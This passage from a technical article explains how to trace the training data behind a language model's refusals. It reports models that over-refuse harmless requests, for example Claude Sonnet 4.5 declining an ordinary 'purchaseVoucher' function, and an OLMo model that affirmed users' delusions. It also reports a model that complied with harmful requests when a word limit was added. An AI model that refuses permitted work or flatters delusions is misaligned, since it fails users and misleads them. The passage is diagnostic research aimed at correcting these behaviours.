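They scored 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmless answers. One feature responded to requests to describe religious or ethnic groups, and its coefficient was negative because the original model often complied with such requests. Refusals and harmless answers changed the feature's strength by about the same amount, but refusals did more to raise the probability of refusing. The example that raised this coefficient most was a refusal to "identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog made the violence feature count more toward refusal, as one would expect. It also made the religious and ethnic feature count more toward refusal, and a feature for copyright-permission requests count more toward complying.

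The policy is only a rough model of the decision. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were correct 69.6% of the time, while always guessing "complies" would have been correct 68.0% of the time. An example that changes refusals in ways the 75 features don't capture would look unimportant.

Another problem with the overall influence score, $\sum_j\Delta W_jW_j$, is that it measures whether an example pushes the policy further in its current direction, which may not be toward refusal. The religious and ethnic feature had a coefficient of about −3, and the warthog refusal raised it by about 0.5. This change favors refusal, but it contributes about −1.5 to the score.

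To test the method, Habibi and colleagues removed examples and fine-tuned again. An automatic rule flagged 86 examples by their overall score. Reviewers also read the features that individual refusals had changed most, and chose 34 refusals whose effects did not match their content. A language model then judged replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The published accuracy figures imply these counts.

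| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without the 86 flagged by rule | 96 | 36 |
| Without the 34 chosen by reviewers | 96 | 28 |

Removing the 34 examples the reviewers chose prevented ten false refusals and one correct refusal, which raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. However, all 34 were refusals, so removing 34 random refusals might have had a similar effect. The researchers did not run that comparison, and they trained each model only once.

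### Tracing refusals that a model lost

The strongest retraining evidence on refusals comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during preference training (DPO) to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor unless the user added "no more than 50 words".

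The researchers collected 150 such prompts. For each, they took the average activations on the later model's harmful answer and subtracted those on the earlier model's refusal. They then averaged these differences into one direction. They represented each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the same way, as the activations on the preferred reply minus those on the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request that the rejected reply refused.

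Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training lowered the rate of harmful replies by 63% on 120 separate prompts. The reduction was larger than from removing random pairs, pairs chosen by a language-model judge, or pairs chosen by LESS, a gradient-based method. The retrained model did not refuse more harmless requests on XSTest. Scoring the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The judge and the gradient method did better at the smallest number of removals.

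Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the top pairs lowered the harmful rate by 78% and slightly reduced math performance. As with rewriting, this does not prove that the original labels caused the whole problem.

Grouping by source worked best. Twenty language models had written the replies, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the harmful rate by 84%. A developer can therefore trace much of this behavior to a few sources, even though thousands of pairs contributed. But removing those four models' data probably removed far more than 30,000 pairs, so the comparison does not show that sources are better targets than individual pairs.

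### Combining scores across prompts

Averaging scores over many prompts reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording, but a single extreme score can decide the ranking. Suppose two training examples have these scores on five prompts.

| Example | Scores on five prompts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean ranks A first, and the median ranks B first. If we want to change the average log-odds of refusal, the mean is correct. But suppose the scores accurately predict how much deletion would lower the log-odds, and the model refuses each prompt half the time. Deleting A would reduce refusals from 50% to almost zero on one prompt, which lowers the average refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Deleting B would reduce them from 50% to 27% on all five, which lowers the average by 23 points. The mean overstates A's importance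 for the refusal rate because once the rate on a prompt is near zero, lowering the log-odds further barely changes it.

A is the right answer if the developer wants to explain the model's behavior on the fifth prompt. If that prompt is the balloon question and the other four concern locks, knives, fireworks and bleach, the median would discard the example the developer is looking for.

The developer can tell a narrow cause from a noisy score by rewording the balloon question several ways and taking the median score over the rewordings. If A scores near 10 on most of them, it is probably a real cause. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that such failures usually survive rewording. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write an ordinary function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because of its financial vocabulary. They reworded each prompt from their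 search 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version, and the failures became only slightly less common.

Scores can also differ in scale from prompt to prompt, so one prompt may dominate the mean even without an outlier. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting each prompt's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the scales comparable but doesn't remove outliers.

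Voting limits both problems. *ICONS* (Wu, Xia et al., 2025) gave each training example one vote for every task on which it scored in the top 20%, then kept the examples with the most votes. A model that answers questions about images retained 98.6% of its full performance when trained on the selected fifth of the data, compared with 95.8% for a random fifth. Voting needs many prompts to work well. With five unrelated prompts and a 20% cutoff, about 6% of irrelevant examples would get at least three votes by chance, or about 74 of the 1,280 examples in the balloon model's training set.

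When several examples act together, it matters whether the developer adds their scores before or after taking the median across prompts. Suppose five refusals share a template, and each scores 10 on a different one of five prompts and zero on the other four. Each refusal has a median of zero, so the medians add up to zero. If the developer first adds the scores for each prompt, the group scores 10 on all five prompts and has a median of 10.

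### Attributing a value

A value is a consideration, such as privacy or ambition, that shapes how a model answers questions without a single right answer. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) tracked 265 values through the training of OLMo 3 7B. Each of its 43,960 questions implicitly set two values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each reply favored each value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these judgments into a ranking of the values.

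For some values, including respect for intellectual property, the reply that expressed the value most strongly was usually a refusal. A model that refuses more will therefore appear to hold those values more strongly, and attribution may return ordinary refusal examples. The researchers wrote new questions that rarely lead to refusals. Changes in the value rankings still correlated with refusal on these questions, but less strongly. Contrasting two helpful replies that express different values is thus a safer way to attribute a value than contrasting a helpful reply with a refusal.

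The causes also seem to be spread across many training examples. The researchers tried to predict how training would change a model's values by averaging the activations or text embeddings of the training data. The predictions were better than chance in most cases, though the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. If a handful of extreme examples had determined the average, most 1% samples would have missed them and produced different predictions.

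A ranking always has a top example, even when the cause is spread across many examples. After preference training, the same OLMo model began to affirm users' delusions. The top-ranked pair favored complying over refusing, but the bottom-ranked pair favored refusing, and it was not clear from the ranking why the model became more inclined to comply. Comparing large parts of the data was more informative. Fine-tuning on only the safer half of a collection of user conversations made the model safer than fine-tuning on all of it.

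### A procedure for the balloon refusal

A developer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Define the contrast. Write 20 or more rewordings of the balloon question and set half aside for the final test. Sample replies to the others and use the log-odds of refusal as the behavior function. Check a sample of replies by hand to make sure that it tracks refusals.
2. Score every training example with and without normalization, on several fine-tuned models. Keep the range of each score as well as its average.
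3. Read the examples with high leverage or self-influence. Correct wrong labels, but keep rare examples whose labels are right.
4. Group near-duplicates by template, source or gradient similarity. For each prompt, add the unnormalized scores within a group. For normalized scores, add the gradients first and normalize the total.
5. Combine each group's scores across the rewordings with a median, or with a trimmed mean if there are dozens of them.
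6. Remove the top groups and retrain from the same starting point, with about ten random seeds. Do the same after removing random examples, and after removing examples that a classifier chose from their text alone.

The random examples should contain the same mix of refusals and ordinary answers as the top groups. Otherwise, the model may refuse less only because it was trained on fewer refusals. The final test should use the rewordings the developer set aside and harmful requests that the model should refuse.

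With three removals and an unfiltered baseline, at ten runs each, this takes about 40 fine-tuning runs, plus those for scoring. Ten runs per condition can reliably detect only effects about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The developer should therefore remove a few whole groups together first, and test them separately only if the combined effect is clear.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
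| Contrast | Goodfire tested it on refusals by retraining |
| Normalization | Habibi and colleagues tried it on refusals, where it reversed the expected order of refusals and harmless answers |
| Reading high-leverage examples | Carried over from regression |
| Grouping | Goodfire tested groups by source; grouping near-duplicates comes from regression |
| Robust combination | Carried over from robust statistics; Wu and colleagues tested voting on image questions |
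| Removal against random and text-based baselines | Goodfire and Rosser and Lee tested it on refusals |
| Several seeds | Paulo and colleagues tested it on bad advice |

If removing the top groups works no better than removing random examples, the ranking may be wrong, or enough similar examples may remain for the model to learn the same refusal. The developer can distinguish these cases by removing all 256 safety examples. If the balloon refusal persists, the model probably learned it before fine-tuning, and the developer won't find its source by ranking the 1,280 examples. If it disappears, the safety examples together caused it, and rewriting them may work better than searching for a few to delete.
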